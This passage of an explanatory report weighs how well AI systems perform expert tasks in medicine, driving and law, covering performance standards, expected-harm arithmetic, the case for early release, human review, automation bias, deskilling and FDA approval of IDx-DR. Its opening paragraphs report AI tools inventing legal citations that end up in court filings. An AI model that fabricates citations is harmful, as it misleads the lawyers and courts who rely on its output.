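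The count shows that people regularly sign court documents without catching the invented citations in them. It cannot be used to calculate how often AI invents citations, because nobody knows how many court documents people write with AI. If the number of such documents grew tenfold while the number of cases tripled, the rate would have fallen by 70%. The database also includes only invented citations that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. As judges and opposing lawyers get better at spotting them, the count can rise even if the errors become rarer.

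It also doesn't show which tools are to blame. A court may not find out which program someone used, and a free chatbot with no legal database differs from the products law firms buy.

### The evidence by task

| Task | Best evidence | Autonomous or supervised | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading mammograms with a radiologist | MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women | Supervised | At least as good as two radiologists, within the trial's margin |
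| Clearing low-risk mammograms | The Córdoba trial, 31,301 women read both ways | Autonomous in the comparison, but people also read every image | More cancers found, too many recalls, interval cancers unknown |
| Advising clinical officers | The Penda Health trial, 9,691 patients | Supervised | Better notes, no proven benefit to patients |
| Interviewing patients before a visit | AMIE at a Boston clinic, 100 patients | Supervised, with a physician watching live | Promising, but too small to show safety |
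| Advising the public | The Oxford trial, 1,298 people with invented illnesses | Autonomous | No better than a person's usual sources, with models from 2024 |
| Warning of sepsis | The Michigan study of Epic's first model, 38,455 hospital stays | Supervised | Missed two-thirds of cases |
| Answering legal research questions | The Vals AI comparison with lawyers, about 200 questions | AI alone in the test, supervised in practice | Comparable to lawyers on set questions, but every citation needs checking |

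## Which standard of performance counts as good enough

In the Córdoba trial, the AI method found more cancers than double reading but recalled too many women. Whether a screening programme should still use the method depends on the standard the programme applies.

Five standards compete in medicine, driving and law. A system may be good enough if it

- does better than the average practitioner
- does at least as well as a careful and competent practitioner, meaning one who has the necessary skills and is paying attention
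- does better than whatever the person would otherwise get, which may be no care at all
- keeps the risk of harm below a fixed level, however well or badly people do the job (a safety-based standard)
- has the lowest expected harm of all the options, counting severe errors more heavily than minor ones.

### Fewer errors but more harm

To calculate expected harm, a hospital gives each type of error a weight that reflects how bad it is:

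expected harm per case = the sum over all types of error of (share of cases with that error × its weight)

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 2% of cases and a doctor in 3%, but the system makes a severe error in 0.2% of cases and the doctor in 0.05%. Suppose also that a severe error counts 50 times as much as a minor one.

| | AI system | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors per 10,000 cases | 20 | 5 |
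| Minor errors per 10,000 cases | 180 | 295 |
| Harm from severe errors | 0.002 × 50 = 0.1 | 0.0005 × 50 = 0.025 |
| Harm from minor errors | 0.018 × 1 = 0.018 | 0.0295 × 1 = 0.0295 |
| Expected harm per case | 0.118 | 0.0545 |

The system makes a third fewer errors but does more than twice as much harm.

This result depends on how much worse a severe error is than a minor one. Over 10,000 cases, replacing the doctor with the system would prevent 115 minor errors and cause 15 additional severe ones. The two options are equal if a severe error is about 7.7 times as bad as a minor one (115 ÷ 15). If a minor error means a needless blood test and a severe one means a death, almost anyone would set the ratio far higher and keep the doctor. If a minor error keeps the patient in bed for a day and a severe one for a week, the ratio is 7 and the system is the better choice.

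People may also care about more than the size of the harm. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that society tends to overestimate the danger of a nuclear meltdown and underestimate the danger of traffic, and may reject a net gain in safety if it comes with a particularly frightening risk.

Severe errors are also hard to measure because they are rare. In a test of 1,000 cases, this system would have a 13.5% chance (0.998^1,000) of making no severe errors. If it made none, its expected harm would appear to be about 0.018, a third of the doctor's.

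A system can meet some of the five standards and fail others. Suppose careful doctors err in 1.5% of cases, 1% of patients who get no care suffer severe harm, and the health service allows at most one severe error per 1,000 cases.

| Standard | Comparison | Does the system meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average practitioner | Errors in 2% of cases against 3% | Yes |
| Careful and competent practitioner | Errors in 2% of cases against 1.5% | No |
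| What the patient would otherwise get, where there is no doctor | Expected harm of 0.118 against 0.5 | Yes |
| Fixed limit | One severe error per 500 cases against a limit of one per 1,000 | No |
| Lowest expected harm, where there is a doctor | 0.118 against 0.0545 | No |

### The average practitioner

A few very bad practitioners can make the average easy to beat. Suppose 90 drivers out of 100 have one crash each over a certain distance, and the other ten, who drink or look at their phones, have 11 each. The average is two crashes. A driverless car that averaged 1.5 crashes over that distance would be 25% safer than the average but more dangerous than nine drivers out of ten.

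The average also depends on things other than the driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a fleet of new driverless cars with a death rate 10% below average. All of the improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack, and the same new cars would be even safer with a human driver. If we compared this fleet with the average driver in an average car, we would wrongly attribute the benefit of emergency braking to the computer driver.

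### Careful and competent: the British test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make the roads safer overall. *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes "careful and competent" as the legal benchmark for human drivers too.

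The choice followed years of disagreement. According to the government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland considered three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who is never at fault for an accident, or safer than the average driver. All respondents wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When a later consultation proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

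In June 2026 the government published ten draft principles. The draft keeps the "careful and competent" standard, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents had called this standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that a planned international regulation uses the same one, and that asking for more would delay vehicles that could save lives. The consultation closed on 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, says the final statement will go to Parliament in 2027.

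The draft defines the standard mainly through behaviour. A vehicle should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and take particular care around people such as cyclists and children. Any comparison with human drivers should use sober, attentive British drivers who follow the rules. An examiner can check much of the vehicle's behaviour before it goes into service, whereas crash statistics come only afterwards. But the government assumes that vehicles that behave well will be safe. Britain has no large self-driving fleet on which to test that assumption, and a vehicle could pass every behavioural test and still crash in a way no examiner had thought of.

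A vehicle can also crash rarely and still do things a careful driver would not. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, yet its cars have driven past stopped school buses. The American investigation covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026), or about three-quarters of the company's own fleet, according to St-Pierre. Koopman and Widen argue that a good overall record should not excuse such behaviour, just as 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse someone who gets drunk and runs a red light.

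### What the person would otherwise get

Both standards assume a practitioner is available. The argument from lack of access is that many people have no access to a doctor or lawyer, so a system that is worse than a professional can still leave them better off. Banning the system in the table above because doctors make fewer severe errors would not protect people who have no other help.

The argument is sound if the system is better than what people would otherwise use, which is seldom nothing. In the Oxford study, the alternative was mostly an internet search or people's own knowledge, which served them at least as well as a chatbot. The Penda Health trial made the right comparison for this standard by testing the AI tool against the clinical officers' usual way of working, and it found no proven benefit to patients.

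A system approved for people without a doctor may also attract people who have one. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 people, 50 suffer severe harm if they get no care, 20 if they use the system and five if they see a doctor. Severe harms then fall by 30 for every 1,000 people who switch from no care to the system, and rise by 15 for every 1,000 who switch from a doctor. The system reduces severe harm overall as long as fewer than two people switch from a doctor for each person who switches from no care.

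The alternative to the system can change over time. A government that has a cheap system might train fewer doctors, and the system would then partly cause the shortage that justified it. A regulator could guard against this by approving the system only for places with a shortage and repeating the comparison every few years.

### A fixed limit on risk

A fixed limit, such as aviation's one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, does not depend on how well people do the job, which makes it useful when a machine creates a danger that has no human equivalent. It also prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each new system only has to perform almost as well as the one before.

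A fixed limit on errors can keep out a system that would help. If the limit is one severe error per 1,000 cases, a program that makes one per 800 is rejected, even if the doctors it would replace make one per 500. The limit can also let in a program that is worse than the doctors, if the doctors' error rate is already well below it.

It is also not obvious where to set the limit. Koopman and Widen cite a survey by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe.

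A numerical limit also requires a lot of evidence. The British government considered requiring self-driving vehicles to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that trials would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met the target. Many regulators use a verbal standard instead. In the United States and the European Union, the usual test is the absence of unreasonable risk, while in Britain the risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Koopman and Widen explain that regulators who apply these tests mostly ask whether the maker could have reduced a particular danger further, and pay less attention to the overall rate of harm.

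### The argument for early use

The best-known defence of a low standard is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report on driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. The argument, which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises, has four steps:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016.
2. Cars that are even slightly safer than the average driver would cause fewer deaths over the same distance, so each year of waiting costs lives.
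3. Driverless cars improve with experience of different roads, weather and situations, and they gain it faster when many people use them.
4. Early release therefore saves some lives immediately and also makes much safer cars available sooner.

Kalra and Groves conclude that waiting until self-driving cars are nearly perfect would lead to far more deaths than it prevented. They modelled waiting and releasing the cars earlier under 500 sets of assumptions about the future. Earlier release saved more lives in the near term under most of these sets, and in the long term under all of them.

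| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Driverless cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release example, the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and says this did not influence the report.

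The comparison assumes that a regulator can tell when a car has become 10% safer than the average driver. Kalra had earlier calculated with Paddock that demonstrating even a 20% improvement in the death rate would take 11 billion miles of driving. RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure whether a car has reached a given level of safety. A regulator who wanted good evidence before release would have to demand a much larger improvement, because a test of practical size can detect only a large one.

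### Who is harmed

The argument covers how many people die but not who they are. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a driverless car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. This saves 900 lives overall, but pedestrians bear a new risk so that car occupants can be safer. Early release may also shift risk from future road users to today's. If driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers at first and improve later, some people die now for the benefit of future road users.

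*The Enemy of Good* partly avoids the second problem, because the cars in its scenario are already safer than the average driver when they go on sale. The first can be checked against crash data. According to the British consultation paper, over 56.7 million miles Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists seem to have benefited so far along with everyone else, though another company's cars might do worse.

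A regulator could also forbid any increase in risk to any group. In Goodall's example, a complete ban would protect the 100 pedestrians but sacrifice the 1,000 occupants, so it would be better to approve the car only once its maker had fixed the danger to pedestrians. The British draft forbids only a "disproportionate" increase, which allows some trade-offs.

### Whether early failures would delay adoption

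*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) warns that society is unlikely to tolerate deaths caused by machines, and that the industry could face a "winter" in which progress stops for years. Kalra told RAND that a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life, and that the right time to release the cars is probably when their performance is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

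By a rough calculation, if every car in America were 10% safer than the average driver, about 3,700 fewer people would die each year, or 74,000 over 20 years. If every car were 90% safer, 33,300 fewer would die each year. A backlash that delayed the 90% safer cars by two and a half years would therefore lead to more deaths than 20 years of the 10% safer cars had prevented.

Experience so far suggests that one company's failure need not stop the others. Cruise suspended its driverless taxis after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. Waymo continued, and its total driverless mileage rose from 56.7 million miles in January 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026. But Waymo had a much better record than a car only 10% safer than the average driver would have, so its growth doesn't show that the public would accept such a car.

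### Whether use brings improvement

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates deaths based on how quickly the user assumes driverless cars will improve. The model does not predict that rate, so the 500 scenarios show what early release would achieve if the cars improved, but are not evidence that they would improve.

Waymo's record is consistent with improvement but doesn't prove it. Its reported reduction in serious crashes has risen from 85% over the first 56.7 million miles to 95%, but such crashes are so rare that chance could explain the change. The investigation into how its software handles school buses concerns a fault that may have persisted after an attempted fix. Self-driving cars should improve with use, since crashes are easy to notice and engineers can study the recordings. A system whose mistakes stay hidden is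 less likely to improve. If a hospital never finds out which cancers its program missed, it could use the program for ten years without learning how to correct it.

The case for early use is therefore a strong reason not to demand perfection, but it gives much weaker support for releasing a system that is barely better than average. It is most convincing when the improvement is large enough to measure, the developer learns about the system's mistakes and no group of people becomes less safe.

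### When to give up control

Experts must also decide what to do when they disagree with a system that has a better record than theirs. Millar and Kerr discuss this in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* with reference to IBM's Watson, the program that beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011. They call a robot an expert if there is strong evidence that it consistently gets better results, on average, than the average human expert on a well-defined set of tasks.

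The argument for letting a robot decide relies on medicine's accepted principle of choosing the option that the best evidence favours. A doctor who ignored good evidence for one drug and prescribed a less effective one would have to justify that choice. If the evidence shows that a robot makes better decisions than doctors, the robot should decide, by the same principle.

Millar and Kerr test this on urgent cases in which a doctor disagrees with the robot and there is no time to compare reasons. Sometimes the doctor will be right and overriding the robot will save the patient, but nobody can identify those cases when the decision has to be made. A doctor who overrides the robot successfully has had moral luck, meaning that the choice turned out well for reasons the doctor could not have known.

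A robot that is right nine times out of ten will sometimes disagree with a person who is right seven times out of ten. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and their mistakes are unrelated, only the robot is right in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3) and only the person is right in 7% (0.1 × 0.7). They therefore disagree in 34% of cases, and the robot is right in 79% of those (27 out of 34).

However, a record of average success is not always the best evidence about a particular patient. The doctor may have smelled alcohol on the patient's breath or heard something from a relative that the robot doesn't know. Millar and Kerr reply that both sides in a disagreement usually think their own evidence is clearly better, so a doctor's confidence does little to show who is right. That is true of a single case, but a hospital can record hundreds of disagreements. If doctors who override the robot for a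 certain reason are right more than half the time, the evidence supports letting them do so.

A definition of expert performance also needs the right measure of success. If a hospital counted only errors, a system that made fewer errors than a doctor but did more harm would count as an expert, and giving it control would hurt patients. Even a system with lower expected harm might make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, which a comparison with one average doctor would not reveal.

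### Decisions that may need a person

Millar and Kerr also describe a paradox. Evidence is the reason for giving the robot control, but there may be no evidence that explains a particular decision it then makes. If the robot makes a fatal mistake, the hospital may only be able to tell the family that it is usually right.

Greater accuracy may not be enough for some decisions. A court that sends someone to prison or takes a child from its parents uses power over people who have a claim to be heard and to get reasons from someone answerable for the decision. A program might predict reoffending more accurately than any judge and still be unable to meet that claim. On this view, a lower error rate does not compensate for denying people a hearing and reasons, because they are denied these even when the decision is correct.

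Other decisions have no error rate to compare. Whether to continue a painful treatment that might give a dying patient another month depends on what the patient values. A program's estimate of the chance of another month can be right or wrong, but there is no reference standard for judging whether the month is worth the pain.

The main objection is that insisting on a human decision-maker can also harm people. If judges convicted three innocent defendants in every 100 and a program convicted one, keeping the judges would send two more innocent people to prison. Those two might gladly give up their right to a human judge. The objection is very strong for questions of fact, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and few patients would choose a less accurate reader just because it was human. It is weaker when people disagree about what the decision should achieve. These two kinds of question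 can often be separated, with a program estimating the risk and a person deciding what to do about it.

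## Whether human review makes an AI decision safer

Supervised use relies on the person who approves an AI system's outputs to catch its errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases. A reviewer who corrects 60% of those errors leaves 0.8% of cases wrong. If the reviewer also wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs, that adds another 0.98%, for a total of 1.78%, only slightly below the original 2%. A reviewer who makes as many mistaken overrides but corrects only 40% of the errors leaves 2.18% of cases wrong, which is worse than no review.

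In general, if the system's error rate is e, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly overrides a share w of its correct outputs,

share of cases wrong after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces the number of errors only if c is greater than w × (1 − e) ÷ e. When w is 1%, the threshold for c is as follows.

| System's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer must correct to break even |
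|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.5% | Impossible |

The better the system, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. However, the formula counts all errors equally. A reviewer who catches the severe ones can reduce harm even if the total number of errors rises.

### Automation bias

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested rating that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms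 correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Radiologists may be more careful in a clinic, since no patient depended on their answers in the experiment.

Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the rest. Since only half their cases were affected, their scores on those cases probably fell by about twice the average difference.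 All the doctors had access to AI recommendations, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better without them.

People also defer more when an output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. It adds that giving reasons does not reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found something similar with citations. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and let them change their answers. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in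 only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary care that found no sign that doctors simply copied the chatbot. Researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show what they did when it was wrong.

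### People with AI against AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare different tasks, they measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the combination usually did better than the person alone, by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone, by an average of 0.54.

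One set of experiments analysed by Vaccaro and her co-authors shows that people working with an AI can do better or worse than the AI alone. People identified birds and spotted fake hotel reviews, and the AI was 73% accurate at both tasks. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

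Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI, in 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall is less certain than the gain because only 171 of the results came with a test of the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

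Trials with doctors fit this pattern. In a 2024 trial with 50 doctors, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access to GPT-4 made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, although the model alone scored far higher. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this result with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with the doctor's and commented on where they differed. The 70 doctors in their trial improved by 7 to 10 points.

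| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

We calculated the 87.5% figure for CORA from the published counts. We give a range for AI alone in the Everett trial because the paper's abstract and results report different figures. The AI-alone score is based on only 30 responses, and the difference between it and the assisted doctors' scores could be due to chance.

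Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested a stronger model, GPT-5.4, with 101 American generalist doctors, who wrote treatment plans for cases that had originally gone to specialists. Doctors with AI wrote better plans than doctors without it, but worse ones than many AI systems produced alone. The doctors with AI often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own.

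In the same study, more than 80% of the AI systems' potentially severe errors were omissions of something the patient needed. Review is poorly suited to catching omissions because a doctor can check every item in a plan and approve it without noticing that a vital test is missing.

### When the combination wins

The counts from the CORA study show where the doctors lost ground.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
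|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor right after seeing CORA's answer | 577 | 31 |

If we treat the doctors as reviewers of CORA, they caught 34% of its errors (31 of 92) and wrongly overrode 10% of its correct answers (67 of 644). To offset those mistaken overrides, they would have had to catch 73% of the errors. The questions CORA got wrong were also harder for the doctors, who got 48% of them wrong at first, compared with 27% of the others.

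The result depended on the 219 decisions in which only CORA or only the doctor was right at first. CORA was right in 78% of these, so the doctors had to pick the correct side more than 78% of the time to beat it, but they did so only 64% of the time. They rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times and abandoned their own correct answer 17 times, so they trusted it too little more often than too much. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists who also trusted AI too little. The AI outperformed most of them at reading chest X-rays, but on average its help did not improve their performance because they gave its output too little weight.

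A person and an AI system together do better than either alone if the person can tell which is right when they disagree. That is more likely when the person is better at the task or knows something the system doesn't. Dividing the job between them may work better than having both do all of it. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations that divided the work did better, though the studies differed in other ways that could explain this.

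### Selective delegation

One way to divide the work is by case. In selective delegation, the system handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person:

1. The system produces an answer and a confidence score for each case.
2. The deployer sets a threshold for the score.
3. Above the threshold, the answer takes effect without review.
4. Below it, a person decides the case.
5. The deployer checks a random sample of the unreviewed answers and adjusts the threshold if too many are wrong.

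The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. Let q be the probability that the system is right about a case, h the probability that the person would get it wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision and r the cost of a review. Leaving the case to the system costs (1 − q) × L on average, and passing it on costs r + h × L. The system should therefore decide when

q > 1 − h − r ÷ L

Suppose a review costs $20 and the person is wrong 3% of the time.

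| Cost of a wrong decision | Threshold |
|---|---|
| $200 | 87% |
| $1,000 | 95% |
| $20,000 | 96.9% |

As errors get more expensive, the threshold approaches 97%, the person's own accuracy. Above that point, a review would add errors as well as cost. h must also be estimated from the kind of case that the system passes to the person. If these cases are hard and the person gets 10% of them wrong, the threshold for a $1,000 error falls to 88%.

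This assumes that the system is right 95% of the time when its confidence score is 95% (calibration), and that its scores separate right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). Suppose a system handles 800 of 1,000 cases itself and passes 200 to a person, who gets 5% of them wrong. In the useful version below, the system would be right in 99% of the 800 cases and 70% of the 200. In the useless version, its overall accuracy is also 93.2%, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

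| Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases | Useful confidence scores | Useless confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the system handles | 8 | 54 |
| Cases the person handles | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 64 |

Without review, the system would make 68 errors. If the scores are useless, the deployer pays for 200 reviews that prevent only four errors, and would do just as well choosing the 200 at random.

The Córdoba mammography trial used selective delegation, and the AI's scores separated the cases well. Known cancers were more than 35 times as common among the women whose images the AI passed on as among those it cleared. Language models are less dependable at separating cases, as the Princeton airline tasks showed, and Wu and colleagues write that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty.

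Passing a case from an AI to a person can also change how that person decides it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. An AI gave separate predictions for three possible causes. Some clinicians saw all the predictions. For others, the AI withheld predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The results below cover only the predictions eligible to be withheld, nearly all of which were wrong.

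| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its normal level but did not reduce missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although they had confirmed beforehand that they understood it did not mean this. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system, which would not have those diagnoses, would probably do worse. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed little of this effect, but they also differed from the others in age and training.

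### Loss of skill

Reviewers need to keep the skills that let them notice errors. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, suggests that regular use of AI may weaken those skills. The Hospitalist reports that four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then chose at random which colonoscopies would use it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell by six percentage points.

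Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, gives reasons for caution in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The centres may have changed other things that the study did not measure. Three months is a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, and they may have changed their habits instead.

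*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter to the journal, argues that doctors naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. It recommends regular sessions with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń's team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses. The team added that if doctors who use AI get worse at working without it, other trials that compare their work with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit.

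A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it, though the data are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then dropped to 36.3% without it, which was not reliably different from their starting rate.

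The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish ones were still using it for some patients, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish situation is more relevant to supervised use, because a reviewer works with the AI every day. If the slightly helpful reviewer in the opening example caught 40% of errors instead of 60%, they would become harmful.

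### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who adds little safety may still take the blame when an automated system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this position, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming a person who had little control over the system can protect the company behind it.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian it had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin argues that people inevitably lose attention when they watch a system that rarely fails. The driver could have left her phone alone, but Uber had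 designed a job that few people could do well for hours at a time. A doctor who has to approve 300 AI outputs in an eight-hour day is in a similar position, with 96 seconds for each.

The main argument for human review is that a named person who must sign off on a decision has a reason to refuse a bad one, and without that person perhaps nobody would refuse. A doctor who signs a prescription has a licence and a reputation to protect, while software has nothing to lose from a bad decision and a company may profit from ignoring a known fault.

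Being responsible for a decision can also push people to agree with the AI. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, points out in the Science Media Centre reaction that a doctor who overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that choice, so agreeing may feel safer, whatever the actual legal risk. Htin describes the same problem for social workers who use risk scores, who can be blamed both for ignoring a score and for following it.

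The reply is therefore convincing only when the reviewer has the time, information and authority to refuse, and refusing carries no greater penalty than approving. Htin would make deployers legally responsible for many of these conditions, for example by training reviewers on the system's known failures, or by having judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. A deployer could also insert known errors into the reviewer's work and count how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses most of them, their approval is poor evidence that an output is safe.

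## How regulators and professional bodies approve AI for expert tasks

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. A worker in a family doctor's clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months.

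### The IDx-DR trial

The developer, IDx, set its main targets before the trial at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The trial enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of the system and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Both the software and the specialists produced a result for 819 participants.

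| | Retinopathy serious enough to refer (198 people) | No such retinopathy (621 people) |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR referred | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR cleared | 25 | 556 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. Adjusted for how the trial recruited people, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. Both were above their targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%.

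The trial required IDx-DR to meet a fixed standard and did not compare it with eye specialists. That makes sense for a system meant for clinics without an eye specialist, where many patients skip their yearly eye examination. The FDA also limited the risk by allowing the system's use only in adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next year's test may catch a case that the system misses.

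IDx carried malpractice insurance and accepted liability for wrong results when a clinic used its system as intended. A family doctor who orders the test doesn't read the images and can hardly be held responsible for misreading them. Other developers have not made this promise.

Later systems can reach the American market more easily because a developer can apply for clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker of EyeArt, a rival eye-screening system, did this in 2020. If the FDA compared each new system only with the one before it, performance could decline slightly each time, so the original targets still matter.

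### Software that the FDA does not review

The FDA regulates medical devices, which include software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It does not regulate the practice of medicine. A 2016 law also excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from a test or monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines.
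- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR counts as a medical device because it analyses images and nobody reviews its reasoning. A program that compares a patient's record with published guidelines and shows the doctor its sources might not count as one. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the conditions for exemption. It said it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

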